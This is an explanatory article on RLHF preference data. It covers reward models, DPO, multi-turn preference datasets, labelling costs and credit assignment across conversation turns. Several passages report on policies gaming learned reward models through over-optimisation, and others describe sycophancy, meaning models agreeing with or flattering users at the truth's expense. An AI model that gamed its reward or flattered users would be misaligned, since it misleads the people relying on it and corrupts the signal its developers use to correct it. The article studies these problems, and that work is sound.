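# Human preference data in RLHF and its limits for multi-turn conversation

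## How human comparisons become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their output. In its most common form, a person reads two replies from a language model and picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices, use them to train a second model that scores any reply, and then adjust the language model so that its replies score higher. OpenAI and Anthropic published assistants trained this way in 2022, and developers have used the method to build chat assistants ever since.

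A *preference label* is a record that a person chose one of two or more model outputs for the same context. The *policy* is the language model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible reply given the conversation so far. The *reward model* gives any output a single score. A *turn* is one message from the user or the assistant, and the *history* is everything in the conversation before the reply being judged.

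Most preference labels compare two replies at one point in a conversation, but people use assistants over many turns and sometimes many months. How much a model can learn from these labels about long conversations depends on how training converts them into a reward.

### Why ask people to compare

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that measures how well the system did. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. For most things people want from a machine, nobody knows how to write a reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. An engineer can write a simple reward that roughly captures the aim, but the robot will often maximise it without doing what people wanted. Demonstrations help only where a person can perform the task. People can recognise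 a good backflip by a one-legged robot, for example, but they can't show the robot how to do one.

Training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to grade in full. So the 2017 team had people judge a small sample and trained a model to predict their judgements on the rest.

The researchers asked for comparisons because people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Comparisons also worked better for training in simulated robotics, where the scale of the true reward varied a lot and made exact scores hard to predict. In Atari games, neither format was consistently better. For text, the main reason Lambert gives in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The winner of a comparison may still be a poor answer, since both replies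 can be wrong and the label records only which one the person preferred.

### From a choice to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the procedure behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, which is still the easiest version of RLHF to follow.

1. Developers take a model that has learned to predict the next word of ordinary text and train it further on replies that people wrote. This is supervised fine-tuning, and it produces the starting model.
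2. They give the starting model a prompt and draw two or more replies. The replies differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
3. A person reads the replies and chooses, or ranks them if there are several.
4. Developers take a copy of the fine-tuned model, swap its last layer for one that outputs a single number, and train it to predict the choices. This is the reward model.
5. The policy, which begins as the starting model, writes replies to fresh prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable.

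The saving comes from step 5, which needs no people. Developers can also go back to step 2 with the improved policy and collect new labels on its outputs. Labels on outputs of the model in training, or of a closely related model, are *on-policy data*, and Lambert reports that practitioners consider them the best kind. Christiano and colleagues showed why in their 2017 experiments. When they used labels only from the beginning of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on indefinitely.

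The link between choices and scores in step 4 is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of reply A. Then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and the higher-scored response's chance approaches 100% as the gap widens. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

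Nobody observes r. Training has to find scores that make the recorded choices probable, and it does so by minimising a loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted. For a context x in which the person chose reply $y_w$ over reply $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all the labels. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. The gap is 1, σ(1) is 0.73, and so the predicted chance that a person chooses A is 73%. If the person does choose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the person chooses B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards each other almost three times as hard as it would have pushed them apart. Now suppose that many people see this pair and exactly 73% of them choose A. The scores are then as good as they can get, yet the average loss is still about 0.58. A reward model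 can't drive its loss to zero on a question that divides people.

The predicted chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same 73% as any other pair one point apart, so the zero point is arbitrary and developers have to pick one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained an OpenAI model to summarise Reddit posts and shifted the scores so that summaries written by people averaged zero.

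The formula describes real choices reasonably well for comparisons similar to the training data. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared predicted probabilities with actual choices. Reward models trained only on judgements of helpfulness were very well calibrated, and those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly under-confident. One known misfit is that the formula implies the chance of a mistake approaches zero when one option is far better, whereas people click the wrong button at a fairly steady rate whatever the gap. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random.

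### Training the policy without letting it drift

It would be natural to train the policy simply to get the highest score. In practice developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to reply y in context x, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$(y|x) is the probability under the starting model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. For a single reply, the reward is the score minus β times the natural logarithm of π(y|x)/$\pi_{\text{ref}}$(y|x). With β at 0.1, a reply that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start loses 0.23 from its score, while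 a reply whose probability has not changed loses nothing.

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. They tested the second reason by training a series of policies with progressively weaker penalties. Light optimisation produced summaries that people liked better. With more optimisation, quality fell while the predicted quality stayed high, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to people's preferences. A learned reward is reliable only for outputs similar to its training data, and optimising hard against it leads the policy to outputs that it scores wrongly.

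### The same labels without a reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed, in an argument of only a few lines, that human preference labels can train the policy directly, without a separate reward model.

The objective with the drift penalty has an exact solution. For any reward r, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

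That is, take the starting model's probabilities, multiply each by a factor that grows with the reward, and divide by Z(x) so that they add up to one. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible reply, which is hopeless. But take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Bradley and Terry's formula needs only the difference between two rewards in the same context. The awkward term β log Z(x) is identical for both replies, so it cancels. Write d(y) for the logarithm of π(y|x)/$\pi_{\text{ref}}$(y|x), which measures how far the policy has moved on reply y. Substituting into the earlier loss leaves

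$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(y_w) - d(y_l)\,]\big)$$

which contains the policy, the starting model and the label, and no separate reward model. This is direct preference optimisation, or DPO.

Suppose β is 0.1, and the policy has made the chosen reply about 148 times likelier than the starting model did and the rejected reply about 148 times less likely. The logarithms of these ratios are 5 and −5, so the expression inside σ is 1 and the loss is 0.31, as in the earlier example. A factor of 148 is large, but over a reply of 200 tokens (the word-pieces a model writes in) it averages about 2.5% per token.

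Each DPO update raises the probability of the chosen reply and lowers that of the rejected one, with a larger adjustment for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. In tests by Rafailov and colleagues on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat the older procedure on summarisation and single-turn dialogue, and was much easier to use. DPO simplifies training but keeps the same formula for how people choose, along with any flaws in that formula.

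### Early history and the amount of human data

OpenAI and DeepMind developed the first deep-learning method for turning human comparisons into a reward, and it did not involve language. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and chose the one that showed better behaviour, typically in three to five seconds. For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues estimated that labour cost about $36 and computing about $25.

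Text took more labelling, with thousands of hours spent on the summarisation project. People preferred the resulting summaries to those of a supervised model ten times the size. InstructGPT then extended the method from one task to whatever customers typed in. Its labellers preferred replies from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion and no such training. Anthropic's team had crowdworkers choose between replies at each step of a live conversation, and retrained the models roughly every week on the new labels.

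| Work | What people judged | Human data |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Short clips of simulated robots and Atari games | 700 comparisons per robot task, 5,500 per game, 900 for a backflip |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries of Reddit posts | 64,832 comparisons |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Replies to customers' and labellers' prompts | About 13,000 prompts for demonstrations; 33,000 more for rankings of 4 to 9 replies each |
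| Bai and colleagues | Replies in conversations with crowdworkers | About 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness |

These datasets are small compared with the text used in pretraining, and a fairly small group of people produced them. InstructGPT used about 40 contractors. At one stage of the Anthropic project, roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data.

### Preference data in late 2026

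Human comparisons no longer dominate this part of training. Where a program can check the answer, for example by matching a number or running tests on code, developers use that check as the reward. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, describe such verifiable rewards as the standard, mainly because a policy can train against them for much longer before the reward stops being meaningful. For other tasks, many developers write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and have a language model grade each reply against it. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), a November study of an Nvidia model, treats reinforcement learning on verifiable or rubric-graded tasks as a routine stage.

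*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese open-weight model, goes furthest in reducing the need for human labels. The model's developers dropped conventional reward models, which need extensive labelling. For tasks that are hard to verify, they used rubrics and a generative reward model, which is a language model that reasons about a reply before judging it. This approach needed only a minimal set of human annotations.

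AI systems have also taken over some of the labelling. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), an early case, used human labels for helpfulness and a language model's judgements for harmlessness. Lambert notes that many teams new to RLHF now skip human data and use AI feedback or someone else's reward model.

Human preferences are still used, though. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) includes an RLHF stage built on two public collections of human choices, one of them from Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses rules and verifiers where possible and has a language model grade research reports against a rubric, but for other tasks that are hard to check it uses a reward model trained on preference pairs, with essentially the loss given above. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a reward model picks the best of several candidate replies to build the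 chat data for supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage than the one reward models were invented for.

Some teams use preference labels to produce the rubrics themselves. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write grading criteria for each research question and rewards it when the criteria rank the reports as people did. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does much the same for emotional-support conversations. In these systems, human choices still determine what counts as good, but indirectly.

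Baldo and colleagues argue for keeping preference models in open-ended work such as counselling and fiction. A rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include, while a choice between two replies can reflect things the chooser could never list. Their own results only partly support this, since policies trained on the preference model alone ended up gaming it. The argument still seems right for conversation, where much of what makes a reply welcome is hard to put into criteria.

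Lambert says that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not public. Most of the available evidence comes from developers who publish their training recipes.

### What the formula takes for granted

A single number has to combine everything a person cares about in a reply, including accuracy, tone, length and safety. It can't represent circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If people choose A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, the formula requires them to choose A over C 88% of the time. Combining different qualities is also difficult. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Training on both sets of labels largely fixed this, but the mix of data then helps determine how much one quality counts relative to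 the other. The strength of people's preferences is also lost. Anthropic's interface let crowdworkers say how strongly they preferred a reply, but the team discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

The reward r(x, y) doesn't depend on who is choosing, so it treats everyone as one population. Imagine that 70% of people always want the short reply and 30% always want the long one. The fitted reward gap between short and long replies is 0.85, exactly as it would be if every person picked the short reply 70% of the time. Training then moves the policy towards short replies for everybody, including the 30% who never want them. How bad this is depends on how much people differ. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four-fifths of their labeller groups and tested them on the remaining fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% for labellers whose choices were in the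 training data. That is a small loss, but all of these labellers were contractors doing the same job under the same instructions. They were also judging requests that other people had written, so they had to guess what the user wanted.

The loss treats each label as independent evidence about a preference the person already had. But ranking nine replies yields 36 pairs that overlap heavily. Ouyang and colleagues found that shuffling these pairs into one dataset made the reward model overfit after a single pass, and they solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. Their solution doesn't account for one labeller's habits across thousands of rankings, or for the links between the four or so choices a crowdworker typically made within one of Anthropic's conversations, where each choice shaped what came next.

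Both replies in a comparison answer the same context x, which is taken as given. In InstructGPT's training, the policy replies once to a prompt, the reward model scores the reply, and the episode ends, so what the user would have said next plays no part.

A less obvious consequence, which Rafailov and colleagues state as a lemma, is that adding the same amount to the scores of all replies in a context leaves every predicted choice unchanged, even if the amount differs between contexts. This is harmless for a policy that answers one prompt at a time, because the best reply stays the same. In a conversation, however, the context is the history, which the assistant helped to write. Labels of this kind can show that one tenth-turn reply is better than another after the same nine turns, but not whether those nine turns left the user better or worse off than nine different ones would have.

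## What one preference label compares in a multi-turn dataset

Some preference labels cover more than a single reply, depending on what the person was comparing. Datasets that count as "multi-turn" differ a good deal in what people compared.

### Replies, conversations and assistants

Suppose Dana asks an assistant for a dinner menu for six. Reply A is a full menu built around a lasagne. In reply B, the assistant asks whether any guests have dietary restrictions. Dana wants a menu, so she picks A. Two messages later she remembers that one guest is vegan, and the assistant has to start again. If she had picked B, she would have had a suitable menu in the assistant's next message.

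Dana's first choice is a *turn-level comparison*, a choice between two replies to the same fixed history. It correctly records that she preferred A when she saw it, but it contains nothing about the wasted menu. A reward model trained on many such labels will score replies that ask a question below replies that answer.

A *conversation-level comparison* is a choice between two whole conversations. If Dana could read both the conversation that began with A and one that began with B, she would probably choose the second. But her label would cover everything in both conversations. If the one she chose also included a better dessert, nobody could tell from the label whether she chose it for the question or the dessert.

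People can also compare whole assistants. Dana might use one for a month and another for the next month, then decide which to keep. Only this kind of label could reflect whether the assistant remembered her vegan friend at the next dinner, or whether its questions had become tiresome by the twentieth conversation. But it is very slow to collect, and it doesn't show which conversation, let alone which reply, led to her choice.

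None of the seven datasets described below works on that scale. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had people compare whole conversations for the HUMAINE dataset, but acknowledge that short conversations can't show whether an assistant keeps a consistent persona or gets worse over a long dialogue.

### How one conversation becomes many labels

Most multi-turn labels compare two replies. HH-RLHF, the "helpful and harmless" dataset that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic, shows the usual procedure:

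1. A worker writes a message asking for help with any task that involves only text.
2. Two replies appear, from one model or from two different ones.
3. The worker picks the better reply. (In the harmlessness task, workers try to provoke the model and pick the more harmful reply.)
4. The chosen reply stays in the conversation and the other one disappears. The worker writes the next message, and two new replies appear.
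5. When the conversation is over, developers split it into one training example per choice. Each example contains the history up to that point, the chosen reply and the rejected one.

Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the same split. Lambert calls it unrolling and warns that careless unrolling can bias the training data.

The rejected reply never gets a continuation. Dana's conversation continues from the lasagne reply, so nobody learns where the question would have led. Another worker may choose a similar question and continue from it, but nobody compares the two conversations.

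Each choice also determines the conversation that later replies continue. In HH-RLHF, workers continue helpfulness conversations from the better reply, so these conversations tend to improve, while harmlessness conversations get worse. Bai and colleagues believe that this made it harder to train one model to be both helpful and harmless. They advise others to continue mostly from the better reply, even in safety work.

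The first choice has an even stronger effect in PRISM. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people talk to language models, often about their values or controversial subjects. Up to four different models answer the opening message, and the participant scores each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-scoring model then continues the conversation, so each later judgement compares two replies from that same model. These replies are more alike, and the gaps between their scores are narrower.

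Arena, the voting website, has done nearly the opposite since it changed its interface in May 2025. After each vote, it draws two new models and gives both the winning reply as context. LMArena (2025), the organisation behind the site, found that this affects the rankings. Google's Gemini models won less often in later votes of a session, but the decline from the first vote to the second was smaller when the previous winner was also a Gemini model. The same check gave mixed results for OpenAI's models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better in later votes. A vote later in an Arena session therefore partly measures how well a model continues a conversation that other models began.

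Splitting also gives long conversations more weight. If 90 conversations contain one choice each and 10 contain ten each, splitting yields 190 examples, and more than half come from the 10 long conversations, perhaps from 10 people. In the Arena data, one session reached 118 votes. LMArena counts only the first vote of a session when it analyses topics and languages, so that no session dominates, but its leaderboard counts every vote. Developers could divide each example's weight by the number of choices in its conversation. That would also reduce the influence of long conversations, which are the scarcest part of the data, so it isn't obviously the right fix.

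The usual test of a reward model doesn't reveal these problems because it only measures how well the model predicts the next choice, given a history that workers had produced in the same way. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy on this test was slightly higher for the first choice in a conversation and almost flat after that.

### Seven human datasets

Meta gathered the largest collection, more than 1.4 million comparisons, for *Llama 2* (2023), but outsiders can't use it. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between replies from two variants of the model, and rated how much better the chosen reply was on a four-level scale. Meta collected new labels every week to keep them on-policy.

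In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public dataset, different people wrote the messages and judged the replies. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took real users' messages from two public collections of chats. To avoid using text written by ChatGPT, they deleted the assistant's earlier replies and had other models write new ones. Three to five annotators then compared two versions of the final reply. The annotators therefore saw the user's second message after a reply that the user never read, because the reply it responded to had been replaced. If Dana had written "make it vegan" about a menu, for example, the annotators might see her message below a different menu, or one that was already vegan.

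Chen, Hong and colleagues address the missing continuations in *INTERMT*, a dataset of conversations with both text and images. They used language models to write the user's questions as well as the answers, and continued several branches at once. Each round typically keeps one to three follow-up questions and two to four answers to each. With two questions and three answers to each, the number of paths would grow sixfold every round, and one opening question would lead to 7,776 conversations after five rounds. The team prunes most of them. People then rate single turns and whole conversations. Judge models trained on the conversation-level ratings transferred to turn-level ones more easily than the reverse, which is some evidence that the two kinds of label carry different information. The drawback is that no real user took part in these conversations, so the raters have to imagine what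 a user would have wanted.

| Dataset | Described by | Size | Multi-turn share and length | What people compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Bai and colleagues | About 162,000 comparisons | About four choices per conversation, so roughly three-quarters follow an earlier exchange | Two replies to one history |
| Llama 2 (unreleased) | *Llama 2* | 1,418,091 comparisons | 3.9 exchanges per dialogue on average | Two replies to one history |
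| PRISM | Kirk and colleagues | 8,011 conversations with 27,172 rated exchanges | All conversations; 3.4 exchanges on average | Up to four models' replies, then two from the winner |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Wang and colleagues | 40,476 pairs | 3.5 turns of context on average | Two final replies to a partly rewritten history |
| Arena 140K | LMArena | 135,634 votes | About 30% of votes follow an earlier vote in the session | Two models continuing from shared context |
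| HUMAINE | Petrova and colleagues | 119,890 judgements by 23,404 people | All conversations; minimum 3 turns, median 6 | Two conversations with the same user messages |
| InterMT | Chen and colleagues | 32,459 annotations; 52,600 dialogues | 41.92% of dialogues have five or more turns | Single turns and whole conversations |

The lengths are only roughly comparable. *Llama 2* counts a question and its answer as one turn, which the table calls an exchange, while other papers may count each message as a turn. Even for the same dataset, HH-RLHF, *Llama 2* reports an average of 3.0 turns, while *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports 2.3. Length can also vary widely within a dataset. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the standard deviation of the context length, 4.1 turns, is larger than the mean, which suggests many short histories and a few very long ones.

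Most people end a conversation early when they can stop whenever they like. Arena conversations averaged 1.3 turns in January 2024. On Compar:IA, a similar French site, 88.7% of votes came after a single user message, according to *What Wins a Vote?* (2026). Researchers often discard the multi-turn conversations. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), a study of language models as judges, started with all 135,634 votes in the 2025 Arena release. It kept only first votes with a clear winner in single-turn conversations and applied a length limit, which left 65,636 votes.

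That may throw away some of the better evidence, because multi-turn votes seem to depend less on how a reply looks. In the Compar:IA data, an increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning a single-turn vote, but only 7.4% higher odds of winning a multi-turn vote. The longer conversation may not be the cause, since people who keep talking may differ from those who don't.

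### Sending both models the same messages

HUMAINE comes closest to a comparison of whole conversations with a real user. A participant picks a topic and sends the same messages to two anonymous models. After at least three turns, the participant chooses a winner overall and on four more specific qualities, with ties allowed.

Petrova and colleagues considered letting people hold two separate conversations but decided against it. If one model gives a brief fact and the other a long tutorial, people will naturally ask different follow-up questions, and the conversations diverge until they can't be compared fairly. When both models receive the same user messages, any difference must come from the models.

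But a follow-up can't always suit both replies. Suppose Dana sees the lasagne menu on the left and the question about diets on the right. If she types "one guest is vegan", she answers the question on the right, and the model on the left gets the same information without having asked for it. If she types "something lighter than lasagne, please", she refers to a menu that the model on the right never suggested. Either way, the comparison hides much of the benefit of asking a good question early. Chatbot Arena's 2024 design had the same limitation, since users who couldn't pick a winner kept chatting with both models until they could.

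This trade is sensible for ranking models because it removes a large source of noise, but it is much less suitable for teaching a model how to steer a conversation. *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on personalised models, instead let participants divide their messages freely among several models during a two-minute conversation. The researchers could then treat the number of messages each model received as evidence, though the conversations were no longer matched.

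HUMAINE also shows that a conversation-level label leaves much unexplained. Participants called a tie on the overall winner only 10% of the time, but they did so 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety. They often preferred one conversation overall while seeing no difference on this measure, which is very important to developers.

### Should the person who asked also choose?

In HH-RLHF, the person who wrote the message picks the preferred reply, while in HelpSteer3-Preference, other people do. Lambert lists which approach to use as an open question and credits John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, with inspiring the question.

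The reason to use strangers is to limit sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of the truth. If Dana assumes in her message that honey is vegan, she may prefer the reply that agrees with her. An outsider has less at stake and more reason to check. But only Dana knows what she wanted, so an outsider has to guess. Lambert adds that a live conversation can't continue until somebody picks a reply, so multi-turn collection is barely workable if the writer isn't allowed to choose.

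The practical objection seems answerable. Dana's choices could keep the conversation moving, and outsiders could label the same pairs later from the transcript. Her taste would still determine which histories exist, but each pair would have labels from both her and outsiders. Bai and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when Anthropic researchers judged about 320 comparisons from the test data. The researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. We can't tell from this figure why they disagreed, but it was probably in part because the crowdworkers didn't check the replies, since they often preferred ones with web addresses that didn't work.

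HelpSteer3-Preference has much higher annotator agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). However, Wang and colleagues calculated this after keeping the three closest judgements for each pair and dropping pairs on which even those three differed widely. They dropped these pairs because they considered such tasks too subjective or thought annotators had missed something. This makes the labels cleaner, but it also removes many cases in which the right reply depends on who is asking.

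Comparing existing datasets won't settle whether the way people label replies affects sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) looked for sycophancy in HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, where participants choose a reply at each turn (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). The three datasets differ in how people labelled them, who the users were and what those users claimed. Chatbot Arena, for instance, had more false claims than HH-RLHF and many more users who seemed unwilling to change their minds. Any of these differences could explain a difference in sycophancy.

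### Building pairs that differ throughout

Each preference pair in HH-RLHF contains two conversations that are identical until the last reply. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *MUSIC* that widely used preference datasets consist mostly of single-turn pairs and longer pairs that differ only in the final turn, so reward models get little practice at judging coherence or consistency across a conversation. The designs of HH-RLHF, Llama 2 and HelpSteer3-Preference fit that description. HUMAINE and InterMT don't, but they are newer and used much less often in training.

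MUSIC generates the missing pairs without any human labelling. It takes the opening of an existing conversation and continues it twice, for up to five more turns, with one language model playing the user and another the assistant. In the chosen conversation, the assistant answers normally. In the rejected one, the assistant follows a hidden prompt at each turn to make up a related but different request and answer that instead. The made-up requests are left out of the transcript, so the replies are fluent but don't quite answer what the user asked.

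Li and colleagues added about 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 from Skywork, a public preference dataset, and trained a reward model with 9 billion parameters. They then used it to guide conversations. At each of three turns, an assistant drafted two, four or eight replies, the reward model picked one, and a simulated user responded. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro consistently judged the finished conversations better than those guided by a reward model trained on Skywork alone, and the advantage generally grew with the number of drafts. On RewardBench, a mostly single-turn test of reward models, accuracy rose from 85.7% to 87.2%, with the biggest gain in reasoning. The rise is hard to interpret, since Wang and colleagues argue that quirks in RewardBench's construction make it a poor guide to recent models.

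The multi-turn result is more interesting, but no person judged any of it. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote both sides of the training conversations, simulated the user in the test and then acted as judge, so the reward model may simply have come to match Gemini's judgments more closely. Every reply in the rejected conversations is also bad, whereas each reply in Dana's conversation about the lasagne was reasonable when it came, and the conversation still went worse than it could have. MUSIC widens the comparison from one turn to many, but scoring each reply separately and adding up the scores could detect most of the difference between its chosen and rejected conversations.

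### What the labels cost

Li and colleagues used synthetic pairs because they consider human comparisons of long conversations too expensive. Published pay rates give a rough idea of how the cost rises with length. Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, including a survey. For 1,500 people that would come to about £16,000, or 58p for each of the 27,172 rated exchanges. HUMAINE paid the same hourly rate, and a typical participant took about 15 minutes to hold and judge one pair of conversations, or about £2.25 per pair. At that rate, someone who used each of two assistants for ten minutes a day over four weeks before choosing between them would be paid £84 for a single choice.

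Commercial collection costs more. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at roughly $500,000, with labels arriving in weekly batches over about six weeks. Teams often discard much of the early batches because of poor quality. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) cites another blog's estimate that Meta spent about $8 million on preference data for Llama 2. If that is right, each comparison cost around $5.60. Arena avoids these costs by giving visitors free access to the models in exchange for their votes, but this means it can't ask them to stay for ten turns.

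Replacing human judges with AI doesn't yet work well for long conversations. In tests by Chen and colleagues on InterMT, AI judges agreed with people about 60% of the time on single turns and much less often on whole conversations. The models tested were from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

Companies release very little of the preference data they pay for. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Vendors' default contract terms often forbid release, and companies have commercial reasons to keep the data private. The data they do release soon becomes outdated. Wang and colleagues point out that the models that generated the responses in HH-RLHF were weak by 2025 standards.

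Chat applications can also show ordinary users two replies and record which one they pick. This is cheap and covers real conversations, including long ones, but the labels belong to the company that runs the application. Conversations without labels are easier to find. LMSYS-Chat-1M, which *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) includes in its survey of public collections, has a million conversations from 210,000 users and no preference labels.

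## Rewarding the next reply or the whole conversation

Labels on whole conversations cost much more than labels on single replies. The main reason to collect them anyway is that the reply people like best when they see it can lead to a worse conversation.

### A clarifying question that loses, then wins

Dana asks an assistant for a biscuit recipe. In Britain a biscuit is sweet and crisp, while in the United States it is a soft savoury roll. Nothing in the conversation shows which she means, and the two are equally likely. The assistant can guess and write a full shortbread recipe, or it can ask which kind she wants.

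A rater who sees only the next reply gives the guess 0.7 and the question 0.4, since the question contains no recipe. The whole conversation is worth 1 if the guess is right, because Dana gets her recipe at once, but 0.2 if it's wrong, because she has to explain herself and start again. If the assistant asks the question instead, the conversation is worth 0.9, because she gets the right recipe after sending one short message.

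| | Next reply alone | Whole conversation, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.7 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 |
| Question | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The two ways of judging rank the replies in opposite order, and training amplifies the difference. Under the exact solution behind DPO, with β = 0.1, a model that starts out guessing half the time would guess about 95% of the time if trained on the scores in the first column, but ask about 95% of the time if trained on those in the second.

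An assistant that is nearly sure what Dana means should answer without asking. If its guess has probability p of being right, guessing leads to a conversation worth 0.2 + 0.8p on average, which exceeds the 0.9 for asking once p is above 0.875.

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) turns outcomes like these into labels. Each annotator has one interpretation of the request and checks whether the final answer fits it. The reply that satisfies the most annotators is labeled as preferred. A question could satisfy all of them, compared with half for a guess about biscuits. Ties go to the direct answer, to discourage needless questions.

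### The value of a reply

*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a conversation as a Markov decision process, the standard model of choices made in sequence. The state s is the history so far, and the action y is the assistant's reply. The user's next message depends on everything before it and on chance, and adding it to the history gives the next state. The whole conversation receives a reward r when it ends.

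The value of a reply is the reward that the assistant can expect if it gives that reply now and then carries on with its usual policy π:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,y)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(\text{finished conversation})\;\big|\;\text{reply } y \text{ to history } s,\ \text{then follow } \pi\,\big]$$

If some rewards arrive before the conversation ends, Q is the expected sum of all the rewards still to come. For Dana's request, Q is 0.6 for the guess and 0.9 for the question. Ordinary RLHF is the special case where the conversation ends after one reply, so the value of a reply is its score.

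The π in the formula matters because a question is worth asking only if the assistant uses the answer well. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), which used GPT-4o both to play the user and to grade the answers, found that the main bottleneck was answering correctly after the user had clarified. Suppose the conversation is worth 0.2 when the assistant asks Dana the question but then gets the recipe wrong. Asking then beats guessing only if the assistant gets the recipe right at least 57% of the time. A preference for the question may therefore be correct for a strong model and wrong for a weak one, even with the same user and history.

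### Which reply earned the reward

*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out how much each reply contributed to a conversation's outcome. *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for managing users' emotions, states that a single reward at the end can't show which turn helped and which did harm.

One common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), doesn't try to separate them. It generates several conversations from the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each one's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, applies to everything the assistant wrote in that conversation. If two of four conversations succeed (reward 1) and two fail (reward 0), each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. If the assistant made a mistake in its second reply in one of the successes and repaired it in its third, training reinforces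 the mistake as strongly as the repair. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) sets out to fix this flaw. Over many conversations, training should still make the mistake less likely, because conversations that contain it succeed less often, but learning this way is slow.

When every conversation in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them. This happens often. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* that up to 80% of prompts gave no learning signal when they trained models to call external software.

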